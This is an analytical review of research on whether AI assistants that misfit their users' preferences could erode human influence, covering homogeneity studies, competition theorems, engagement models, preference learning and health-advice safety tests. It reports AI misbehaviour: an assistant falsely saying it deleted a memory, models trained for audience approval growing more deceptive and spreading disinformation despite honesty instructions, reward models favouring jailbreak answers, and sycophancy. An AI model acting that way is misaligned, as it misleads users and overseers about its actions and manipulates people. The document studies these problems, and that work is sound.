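Sharma and colleagues argue that repeated distortions compound. Someone who acts on a false belief ends up in circumstances shaped by it, then makes the next decision in those circumstances. They compare this to people who "lose themselves" for decades in a relationship. This is an analogy, and distortions could also shrink over time, since people who act on a bad idea often discover that it was bad.

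A simple model shows what the claim depends on. Put a person's support for protecting the forest at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose that the assistant's drafts lean towards 4. Let each use move the person by a fraction *w* of the remaining distance. After *n* uses their position is

4 + 4(1 − *w*)ⁿ

With *w* = 0.05, a single use moves them from 8 to 7.8, which they would hardly notice. After 20 uses they are at about 5.4, and they eventually approach 4.

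Now add friends, direct experience and the person's own convictions, which between uses pull them back towards 8. If that pull has strength *r*, their position settles at

(4*w* + 8*r*) / (*w* + *r*)

With *r* = 0.2 the result is 7.2, however many times they use the assistant. The distortion per use is the same in both versions, so the outcome depends on how strongly the rest of life corrects it. That correction happens outside the conversations, so its strength can't be learned from a record of them. Gradual disempowerment would lower *r* as AI replaced friends, newspapers and colleagues, so the compounding claim is more plausible late in the scenario than at its start.

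An assistant that irritates people should make them rely on it less, which would slow any loss of human influence. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about error-prone AI implies that businesses would likewise rely less on it, although they do not apply the point to individual taste. Annoying defaults are therefore unlikely to cause such a loss. The mismatches that could contribute are those that people enjoy or don't notice, and Sharma and colleagues found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than average.

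Disliking an assistant protects people only if they can stop using it. An employee may have to use whatever assistant the company has bought. Kulveit and colleagues also expect network effects to put people who avoid AI at a disadvantage once most news, entertainment and social life passes through it.

### One default for millions of people

Suppose a million people a day ask an assistant for a quick dinner idea without saying whether they eat meat, and it usually suggests chicken. If it suggested lentils instead and one person in ten cooked them in place of meat, 100,000 meals would change each day. Most of those people would be content either way, because their question left the choice open. Some people use such cases to argue for ethically chosen defaults. They argue that no default is neutral, since even the usual suggestion favours existing habits, so developers should take animals and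 the environment into account, explain their choice and let users opt out.

The proposal could be called paternalistic, but it draws attention to a kind of influence that customer choice will not correct, because the user who gets chicken has nothing to complain about and the animals are not customers. However, if a developer deliberately picks the default, influence moves from many people to a few, but humans still hold it. Humans lose it altogether only when a default emerges from training and nobody chooses or notices it.

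Mismatches that differ from person to person have less effect on society as a whole. In the earlier example of three users who want a bluntness of 2, 5 and 8, the errors around a default of 5 cancel out. If each user moves 30% of the way towards the default, their preferences become 2.9, 5 and 7.1. The average is still 5, but the range has shrunk from 6 points to 4.2. A default that matches the average preference can therefore reduce variety without shifting the average, while a default to one side of most people's views also shifts the average.

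Competition might restore variety if rival assistants gave different answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot, then asked more than 70 language models 100 of these questions, 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers were with a program that converts texts into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Identical texts score 1, while random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

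When Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Two models in the Qwen family wrote identical sentences when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. A single model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

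The study also collected 31,250 human ratings, with 25 people judging each item. Models that score answers automatically, including the kind developers use in training, matched these ratings less closely when people disagreed about answers of similar quality. This suggests one way training could favour a uniform style, although the study didn't establish what caused the similarity.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed some of the same data and found the evidence weaker than it looked. Random pairs of answers are a poor comparison because they concern different subjects, and Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the figure for such pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river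 and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in the original study under a setting meant to increase variety. The models did repeat themselves, but a large part of the measured similarity came from answering the same question.

The river metaphor was even more dominant in the reanalysis. It appeared in 90% of the answers Schaeffer and colleagues obtained from the original study and 81% of those they gathered from 15 newer models. The weaver metaphor appeared in only 3% and 14%, respectively. But answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus.

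Neither study measured how varied people's answers to these questions would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. The five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence for the argument about human influence because it did compare models with people. But it measured a secular and individualist lean in the models, not a change in the people who use them.

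Whether this is a safety problem also depends on how easily it can be fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their requests, for instance by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea then fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, though the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. A company could add such wording to its system prompt without retraining the model. If that works in ordinary use, a simple product change could reduce the uniformity, provided that someone has a reason to make it.

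### Assistants that know each user

Personalisation is a more obvious fix for uniform defaults, but it can make people lose influence in a different way. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, describes how in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, a guest essay for AI policy researcher Helen Toner's newsletter, Rising Tide. Bogen argues that assistants with memory will repeat what happened when social media companies tailored feeds and advertisements to each user.

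Her argument rests on commercial incentives. Language models are fairly interchangeable, so a user can easily switch to a better one. An assistant that holds years of someone's history is harder to leave, which gives its developer a reason to collect as much as possible. The developer may then use that history to sell products, promote political views or hold the user's attention. Toner recalls in her introduction that Facebook identified moments when users felt worthless and sold that information to advertisers, who could show beauty products to a girl who had just deleted a selfie.

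Bogen expects assistants to go further because they combine parts of life that people keep apart. The same assistant might draft someone's work emails, interpret their blood tests and later negotiate with a life insurer on their behalf. Users cannot easily limit the information it keeps about them. When Bogen's team tested the controls, an assistant sometimes reported that it had deleted a memory, but further questioning showed that it still had the information. One reader tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT and could not.

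She also identifies a problem for safety testing. The danger she describes arises from combining a model with one person's history, but evaluators usually examine the model on its own. A model could therefore pass every test with an imaginary user and still exploit something it had learned about a real one.

The comparison with social media establishes a motive and a precedent, but Bogen doesn't measure whether personal information makes an assistant more persuasive. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They note that many tests of persuasion require subjects only to change an opinion or give up a small sum, which reveals little about whether AI could talk someone into a dangerous act.

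The writer Scott Alexander disputes the reasoning behind this prediction. He argues that evolution never selected people for the greatest possible skill at such tasks, so there is little reason to think people are near the limit. In a follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends on tools, including AI, as well as biology. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) later repeated some of Alexander's points with newer evidence. But even if the prediction holds, it doesn't fully answer Bogen's worry. A company with a billion users can gain a great deal without superhuman persuasion if its assistant is as good as a competent salesperson, knows each customer's history and never stops working.

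Narayanan and Kapoor also do not claim that markets will deal with every harm. They contrast social media with self-driving cars, where the safer companies did better. They write that sycophancy and AI companions surprised most observers, and that societies should become better able to absorb such diffuse harms. One can therefore call AI a normal technology and still regard some mismatches as safety problems, though Narayanan and Kapoor would expect institutions to have time to respond.

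### Would perfectly fitted assistants prevent it?

If the mismatch causes the loss of human influence, removing it should reduce that loss. If every assistant did exactly what its user would endorse after careful reflection, some steps of the argument would fail, but the most important ones would still hold.

| Step | Support so far | With perfectly fitted assistants |
|---|---|---|
| People hand more work and decisions to AI | Argued from competition and convenience | Probably happens faster |
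| Assistants distort what users believe, judge or do | Partly measured; researchers can see risky conversations but seldom their effects | Does not happen |
| The distortions accumulate across people and over time | Argued; researchers have measured a shared lean in models but not its effect on users | Does not happen |
| AI, with or without a human partner, displaces people who work alone | Argued from competition | Still happens |
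| Institutions need people less and respond to them less | Argued from incentives and history | Still happens |
| AI progress continues until people cannot reverse the loss | Assumed | Still possible |

An assistant that perfectly serves a shop owner who wants lower costs helps her run the business without her three employees, and her rivals' assistants do the same for them. Each assistant does what its user wants, but the employees lose their income and bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system meets its own goals. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a flowchart, based on their scenario, that leads from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and people who cannot afford basic needs, and none of those steps requires an assistant to misread its user.

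Assistants that fit their users better could even speed up the loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues list patience, affection and the ability to personalise among the reasons people will turn to AI for companionship, therapy and art. Mismatches, meanwhile, give people work to do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of future work to consist of specifying what AI should do. If they are right, part of that work exists because assistants cannot yet tell what people want.

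Reducing the risk may also require assistants that depart from what users ask for. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a Senate aide asks which bills to prioritise, based on their chance of passing and their appeal to voters at home. The note's author would like the assistant to answer and then separately point out that a pandemic preparedness bill could matter enormously, even though it scores badly on both criteria. Some users would find this irritating, and the assistant would match their preferences less well.

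Mismatch matters more to the proposed remedies than to the scenario itself. Among other measures, Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep pace with automated competitors. If millions of people bargained, voted or commented on laws through such delegates, a small bias shared across the delegates would distort the mechanism meant to preserve human influence. Matching users' preferences accurately would then be a safety requirement, but not a sufficient one, because even a perfectly faithful delegate has little to bargain with if nobody needs its owner's work, money or consent.

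## Models of whether competition corrects the mismatch

The product-quality view relies on competition to correct assistants that serve people badly. Researchers have reached different conclusions from mathematical models relevant to this because they made different assumptions about what users can judge and what companies can observe. The models can show what would have to be true for competition to work, but they can't establish what will happen in the actual market for assistants.

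### How biased rivals can produce good advice

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AI systems, each sponsored by a different drug company. Every system prefers better treatments, other things being equal, but also favours its sponsor's drugs, so none shares the doctor's aims. But each drug has only one maker, so a biased recommendation that benefits one company hurts the others. If all the companies take part, their biases cancel out when averaged.

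The model is a game that runs in this order:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation policy, which fixes how its assistant will respond to anything the user might write. This step stands for training a model and releasing it.
2. The user learns what the policies are like and picks the provider whose assistant will help her most on average.
3. She consults that assistant, updates her beliefs and takes the action that she expects to be best for her.
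4. Everyone receives a payoff that depends on her action and on the facts. Providers care about what she does even if she consulted a rival.

Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the user's payoff from action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *v*ⱼ(*a*, *y*) be the payoff of provider *j*. The central assumption is that there are weights *w*ⱼ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every set of facts

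|Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

Some weighted average of the providers' interests must come within ε of the user's interests, but no single provider's interests have to be close to hers.

Suppose there are three treatments and two providers:

| Treatment | Value to the user | Value to provider one | Value to provider two | Average of the providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7 | −1 | 3 |
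| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

The user should take B. Provider one wants her to take A and provider two wants her to take C, yet the average of their values equals hers for every treatment, so the condition holds with ε = 0. This shows that the condition can hold when every provider favours a wrong treatment, but not that competition will lead the user to B.

The proof concerns equilibria, in which no provider can gain by changing its policy alone. Suppose the user is doing much worse in an equilibrium than she would with a perfectly aligned assistant. If any provider adopted the aligned assistant's policy, she would choose that provider. No provider would gain from this change, so the weighted average of their payoffs would not rise either. That average is within ε of the user's own payoff, so in every equilibrium she is at most 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned assistant.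 In the example, provider two gets −1 if the user takes A and 5 if it honestly points her to B, so it has a reason to point her to B.

This works only if the providers react to each other. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, when the defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor always prefers a conviction and the defence attorney an acquittal, and their payoffs add up to the judge's. If each ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence reveals just enough for the judge to acquit every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as she would get by convicting everyone without listening to either side. A user who consults several biased assistants may likewise learn little unless each company adjusts its product to what the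 others offer.

The condition also fails when the providers share a bias. If provider two's values were 6, 5 and 1, both providers would prefer A to B. Every weighted average of their interests would then give A a higher value than B, and the user's interests would lie outside the span. Drug companies' biases can cancel because the companies compete for the same prescriptions. But if every AI company profits when people use assistants for longer, this interest doesn't cancel, however many companies there are. The condition is therefore more plausible for an assistant that favours its maker's products than for one that flatters people to keep them talking.

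Collina and colleagues also consider developers who all try to serve the user's interests but make random errors. With enough developers, the errors average out. This requires the errors to be independent, but Zhang and colleagues found a secular and individualist lean in 21 models, which suggests that some errors are shared.

### Many users who want different things

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users and compares two kinds of market. In the personalised market, a provider can commit to a separate policy for each user, as a company can when people have accounts and its assistant remembers them. In the anonymous market, each provider has one public policy for all users, as with a model that anyone can download.

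They use two conditions. Weak Market Alignment requires each provider's payoff to be roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action. Each user's payoff must also be roughly a weighted sum of the parts that concern that user. If *F*ⱼᵢ measures how much provider *j* likes what user *i* does, then

*v*ⱼ ≈ Σᵢ λⱼᵢ*F*ⱼᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) + *c*ⱼ, with an error of at most δ

*u*ᵢ ≈ Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ*F*ⱼᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) + *c*ᵢ, with an error of at most ε

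where the weights λⱼᵢ and *w*ⱼᵢ cannot be negative. A provider that wants as many people as possible to buy a product or vote for a candidate, and cares more about some groups than others, has a payoff of this kind.

Strong Market Alignment requires each provider's payoff to be roughly a weighted sum of the users' own payoffs:

*v*ⱼ ≈ Σᵢ λⱼᵢ*u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *y*) + *c*ⱼ, with an error of at most ε

Providers then do well only when users do well, although they may care about some users more than others. Every user must matter to at least one provider.

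In the personalised market, the weak condition is enough to guarantee that, in every equilibrium, each user's payoff falls short of the benchmark by at most 2ε + 2δμᵢ, where μᵢ is the sum of the ratios *w*ⱼᵢ/λⱼᵢ for that user. The benchmark is the payoff the user would get from a perfectly aligned assistant that knows only what all the relevant providers know. The proof applies the one-user argument to each user separately, which works because a provider can offer one user a better policy without changing anyone else's. Some providers can violate the condition as long as a suitable group of providers satisfies it.

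In the anonymous market, the weak condition allows much worse outcomes. Collina and colleagues prove this with a constructed case, and an illustrative version with round numbers follows. Two firms know which one of 20 funds will do well, and two investors do not. An investor gets 1 for choosing the right fund and 0.1 for not investing. A random guess is worth 0.05 on average, so without advice neither invests. Firm one earns 1/3 if investor one chooses correctly and 2/3 if investor two stays out. Firm two earns the same amounts with the investors swapped. Both investors see any advice that a firm publishes. If one firm is silent, the other therefore earns at most 1/3 by publishing and 2/3 by staying silent too. Silence from both firms is an equilibrium, and each investor gets 0.1 when good advice would have given them 1.

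If the firms can personalise, firm one gains by advising investor one privately, whatever firm two does, and firm two gains by advising investor two. Both investors learn the right fund. Each firm ends up with 1/3, less than if both had stayed silent, so competition hurts the firms and helps their customers.

The anonymous result shows only that users can be left uninformed. If both firms published the right fund, neither could hide it by withholding it alone, so full disclosure is also an equilibrium in this case. The strong condition rules out the bad equilibria when providers can reveal everything they know, because they then want their users to be well informed. But this protection can fail when a new user arrives. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which a provider fully informs its only user until a second user arrives whom the provider wants to keep inactive. The provider then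 stops informing both, and the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3. In the personalised market, a new user does not weaken existing users' guarantees.

These theorems are the clearest formal support for correcting the mismatch through competition and customisation. They favour personalisation partly because users in the model interpret every message correctly and so cannot be manipulated. A provider that knows a user well can withhold information but cannot exploit the user's weaknesses.

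### The test on opinion polls

Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on OpinionQA, a dataset that combines Americans' answers to Pew Research surveys with language models' answers to the same questions. They treated demographic groups as users and models as providers. They defined an answer's value to a group as the share of the group that gave it, and its value to a model as the probability the model assigned to it. They then looked for the weighted combination of models that best matched each group, setting the weights on some questions and measuring the error on others.

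Combinations matched the groups better than the best single model or a simple average, and the fit improved with more models. Even with combinations, the hardest groups to match in the various partitions had errors 5–20% above the average. In the partition by political ideology, very conservative respondents were the hardest to match in both surveys, one from 2017 on gender and health and one from 2021 on the economy and democracy.

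The strong condition fitted less well, with errors 30–40% larger, but the bigger problem was that a single model could give some groups very little weight. Under this condition a user's shortfall can be as large as 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest weight any provider gives that user. With a single model, 1/λ for the worst-served group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, depending on the model. That puts the maximum shortfall between about 14ε and more than 20,000ε. Payoffs run only from 0 to 1, so the upper figure guarantees nothing unless ε is tiny. Adding one or two models reduced 1/λ by orders of magnitude.

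The test has a serious gap, since the theorems concern the largest error over all actions and facts, but the researchers measured average error. A small average error is necessary for a small largest error but doesn't guarantee one. The models also weren't competing for users, so the test checks whether the theorems' condition holds, not whether competition leads to the predicted equilibrium. The payoffs record which opinions a group holds, so a set of models could reproduce those opinions perfectly and still give the group's members bad medical advice.

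The one-user paper reports similar results on other data. A weighted combination of 100 differently prompted versions of a model predicted average human film ratings with about 75% less squared error than the best single version. On ethical judgments the reduction was about 52%, but the "human" judgments came from a language model playing an ordinary person. Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small games with up to six providers. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, and adding a second provider usually raised it considerably.

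### What users have to get right

The equilibrium results require users who choose well, can judge quality and can switch assistants. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised and acknowledge that it assumes users form correct beliefs and use the assistants optimally. They also note that equilibria of such games are hard to compute, so companies might not find them.

In one version of their model, the user makes random mistakes but picks better actions more often than worse ones. She still does nearly as well as she would with an aligned assistant, provided that she reports her beliefs honestly over a long enough conversation and that her information and the assistant's overlap in a suitable way. This result doesn't cover a user who consistently mistakes flattery for good advice, because her errors are systematic and providers can profit from them.

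In the model, a conversation matters only through the action it leads to, so a pleasant answer has no value of its own. If real users instead choose providers by how good the advice feels, the competition that pushed providers towards honest advice would push them towards pleasant advice, and a firm that gave better but less pleasant advice would lose customers. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated potentially disempowering conversations above average, which gives this worry some empirical support, though a high rating does not show that a user would switch providers.

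Switching costs weaken the result. If the user's switching cost is *s*, a rival's better offer attracts her only when the improvement exceeds *s*. The proof then can't rule out an equilibrium in which she is up to *s* worse off, even if the providers' interests span hers perfectly. Switching costs are probably highest in the personalised market, since, as Bogen argues, an assistant that has learned someone's history is hard to replace. Personalisation, which gives every user a good outcome in the theorem, can therefore undermine one of its assumptions. Letting people take their stored history to a rival would reduce this conflict.

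### When people use a product more and benefit less

A company that wants to serve its users well usually infers what they want from what they do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model why this can fail, with social media in mind. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away.

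The model divides a person into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's benefit as welfare. The person views one item after another. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability *p*, in which case the person moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. After each item, the reflective self wants another with probability *q*. Until it has had enough, each item is worth *v* to it on average. The time spent on each item would be worth *W* elsewhere.

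The reflective self gains *v* − *W* per item for an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items. The impulsive self then keeps the person there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which wastes time worth *W*. Expected welfare *S* and session length *T* are therefore

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If *S* would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both are zero. With *v* = 3 and *W* = 1, the formulas give:

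| Pull on impulse, *p* | Lasting interest, *q* | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 3 | 6 |

As the pull on impulse grows, sessions get longer and the user gets less out of them. When only *p* changes, the value of *p* that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero welfare. Slightly beyond that value the user quits, which explains how someone's use can be heaviest just before they delete their account.

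A session of three items can give the user a welfare of 3 or 6, depending on whether the company made its content harder to put down or more rewarding. The company can't tell which it did from session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the company cares only about its users, so the problem doesn't depend on greed.

More impulsive appeal can raise welfare if it also makes each item more valuable. With *v* = 3 + 2*p*, for example, welfare would rise from 4 to a peak of 5 at *p* = 0.5 before falling. A warm, lively assistant may hold people's attention partly because it is better company or explains things more clearly.

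This may not apply directly to assistants, because a social media feed can supply the next item automatically, while a chatbot replies only after the user writes something. Ending each reply with a tempting offer of more help might reproduce some of the feed's automatic pull. People also use assistants for tasks with a definite end, and for these a longer session may just mean that the assistant was slow to understand.

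The model has no rival companies, but adding one could help. The reflective self decides whether to begin a session and can predict how it will go. It would get a welfare of 3 from a rival with *p* = 0.5 and 1 from a product with *p* = 0.75, which has longer sessions, so the rival would attract users from that product. Competition can correct the problem if people choose between assistants in a reflective moment, but it will make the problem worse if they open whichever one they crave.

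### When training averages over hidden differences

Companies also use comparisons between responses to learn what users want. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when the people comparing responses differ in ways the training data doesn't record. They call such differences hidden context.

In their example, a company builds an assistant for college applicants and asks its customers whether they prefer responses that mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose that 80% of customers have high incomes and find the information slightly annoying, so each loses 1 unit of utility, while the other 20% gain 20 units each. The average benefit of mentioning the grant is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, so the assistant should mention it. But customers prefer the response without it in 80%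 of comparisons, and the comparisons don't record how strongly they prefer it, so the company trains the assistant to leave the grant out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard way of training a scoring model on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. If there are *m* possible responses, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers *a* to *b*, the Borda count of *a* is

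BC(*a*) = (1/*m*) Σ_b *p*(*a*, *b*)

where a response has a probability of 1/2 against itself. This is the average chance that a response beats one drawn at random. The proof assumes unlimited data, random pairs of responses and a scoring model that can represent any ranking.

The rule does not always side with the majority. Suppose only 60% of customers have high incomes and there are three possible responses. High-income customers rank no mention of the grant first, a brief mention second and a full page last. Low-income customers rank a brief mention first, a full page second and no mention last.

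| Response | Against no mention | Against brief mention | Against full page | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Brief mention | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| Full page | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

"No mention" beats each alternative by 60% to 40%, but training selects the brief mention. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of methods for learning collective decisions, describes this as a known failing of the Borda rule. Here the failing protects the minority, but only by accident. If the company had never shown raters the full page, which nobody prefers to the brief mention, the brief mention would have lost. An assistant's default can therefore depend on which inferior responses the model happened to produce during training.

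Raters can also exploit the rule. If the high-income customers pretended to prefer the full page to the brief mention, the brief mention's count would fall to 0.43 and "no mention" would win.

The comparison with voting is limited because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while an assistant has an enormous range of possible responses and its model changes as the developer collects more data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* credits this distinction to earlier work by Dai and Fleisig. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that training still ranks responses by average benefit if hidden differences add the same kind of random variation to every response. The problem arises when some responses matter much more to some people than to others. No method that uses only comparisons between responses can always recover the average benefit, however much data it has. A company would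 need other evidence, such as how strongly people feel or what happened to them later.

Competition corrects the mismatch less than one might expect. Rival companies that train their assistants by the same method, on ratings from similar people, will make the same mistake, so switching between them doesn't help. One of them could build an assistant for low-income college applicants, but a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant won't notice that their current assistant fails to mention it, and so may see no reason to switch.

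In one experiment, hidden context weakened protection against deliberate misuse. Raters had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a scoring model on both sets, without labels showing which standard applied to which pair, and tested it on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. It scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgments. The harmlessness-only model was useless for judging helpfulness, so a company could not use it instead.

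The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response, and ranked responses by the low end of the range. One version reduced the rate to 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary combined model. These figures describe scoring models, not finished assistants, and the hidden difference was between two sets of instructions rather than two kinds of people. They still suggest that a company could address the problem by treating disagreement among raters as a warning instead of averaging it out.

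### Competing for approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated what happens when developers optimise language models to win over an audience when competing for sales, votes or attention on social media. In all three settings, the models became more successful and also behaved worse.

| Setting | Competitive gain | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
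| Elections | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even when the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. A company that tells its assistant to be honest could therefore still make it less honest by training it on whatever wins customers.

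The audiences were simulated, so the results depend on how closely those audiences resemble real buyers and voters, who can compare notes, complain or remember that a seller misled them. The percentages are also hard to interpret as measures of harm, because a 188.6% increase in disinformation could be large or small depending on how common disinformation was before. The simulations optimised models for success with an audience but did not test whether the same techniques would work on customers who could check the claims and leave.

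The models in these settings also had a different job from an assistant's. A sales model is deployed for the seller, and people expect sellers to exaggerate. An assistant is supposed to serve its user, and its developer competes to keep that user. The same pressure would apply to an assistant only if users reward answers that mislead them. Collina and colleagues' theorems assume that users can recognise better advice, while in El and Zou's simulations deception increased alongside success. Which of these is closer to the market for assistants depends on how people respond to flattering or misleading answers, and that has to be measured.

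## Tests on models: the same answer for different users, and the effects of tailoring

Researchers don't need to recruit users to check some of the facts that decide between the two views. They can ask a model questions on behalf of people in different circumstances and judge whether the answers would be safe for each person. They can also tell the model about the user and see how its answers change. Such tests can cover thousands of cases, but finding out whether people would act on the advice requires randomised trials.

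In most of these tests, another language model, called a judge, scores the answers. Its scores are reliable only to the extent that it agrees with people who know the subject, and some researchers have checked that agreement much more thoroughly than others.

### Advice that is safe for most people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied advice about health and personal finance. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts and used language models to turn them into general questions on themes such as managing debt or buying a home. They kept six questions for each of eight themes.

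The researchers then recruited people with postgraduate degrees who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice. These professionals invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems that made each other worse, such as a low income, a chronic illness and nobody to turn to. The researchers chose three clients for each theme and level of vulnerability.

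GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any information about the client. The judge, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, based on the likelihood and severity of any harm and whether the answer contained adequate warnings. It rated each answer once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

| Client's vulnerability | Rating for a generic user | Rating for this client |
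|---|---|---|
| Low | About 5 (safe) | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | About 5 | About 4 for health, little change for finance |
| High | About 5 | About 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

The answers were identical in both conditions, so the lower ratings come from giving everyone the same answer rather than from a model treating vulnerable people worse. As in the earlier example of three users and one bluntness setting, the disadvantage falls mostly on a few people, and a test designed around an average user will miss it.

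To test whether users could reduce the problem by describing their situation, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They chose the facts using two rankings of the 14 facts in a client's profile. For each theme, 10 professionals ranked the facts by how much they mattered for safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely the users would be to mention them. The extra facts raised the rating for highly vulnerable clients from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating for a generic user.

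The choice of ranking made no significant difference because the two groups' rankings were so similar. On average, their top five facts had 4.5 in common for health and 3.75 for finance. People therefore seem to know which facts matter, although they may not type what they say they would mention. But a short description still leaves out much of what makes a person vulnerable.

The researchers did not check o3's ratings against experts' ratings, and they warn that the exact numbers depend on the judge and its instructions. A profile that mentions debt, illness and isolation might also lower o3's rating of almost any answer, since even excellent advice carries more risk for someone in that position. Adding a profile did not always lower ratings, which rose slightly for low-vulnerability clients in finance. But the size of the gap doesn't show how much a better answer would help. The researchers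 could test this by having o3 rate advice written by a professional for the same clients.

### Health questions that people had really asked

Invented clients may differ from the people who use assistants. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied the same rating scale to real conversations. They paid 1,252 online workers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories from December 2022 to February 2026. Of the 202,590 conversations, 15,555 were about health.

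Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rated the replies. The researchers gave each conversation the rating of its worst reply and counted a rating of 3 or below as high-risk. Most conversations scored well, with a median of 6 in every country, but the high-risk share ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. In each country, more than half of the people who had asked about health had at least one high-risk conversation.

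The researchers then used a model to collect lasting facts about each person from their earlier conversations, such as chronic conditions and medication. They could do this for 5,657 health conversations from 427 people. When they gave the judge these facts, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points in each country. About a quarter of the conversations first rated low-risk became high-risk, while only 6–10% of those first rated high-risk moved the other way.

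The high-risk share rose most in conversations about fitness and lifestyle, by 26 to 30 points. Fasting and heavy lifting carry little risk for a healthy adult, but they can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a history of surgery. These conversations had seemed among the safest when the judge knew nothing about the person.

This evidence is stronger than that of Kempermann and colleagues in one respect, because real people had asked the questions and disclosed the facts. It still measures risk, and the researchers don't know whether anyone came to harm. One of them read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each, such as unsafe dosing advice or a failure to refer someone to a doctor. This gives some support to the judge's high-risk ratings, but a reader who knows that a conversation has been flagged is more likely to find fault with it. The participants were also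 online workers willing to sell their chat histories, and those with usable profiles had riskier conversations even before the judge saw the profiles.

The profiles contain information that ChatGPT could in principle have had. Early in the period, it had no memory between conversations, so some of the dangerous answers were due to missing information. Memory would have supplied it, which is an argument for personalisation.

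Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also compared successive models and found that the high-risk share, rated without profiles, rose steadily from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. It then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, though few conversations used that model. The product-quality view implies that normal improvement will remove such faults, so a rise over three years counts against it.

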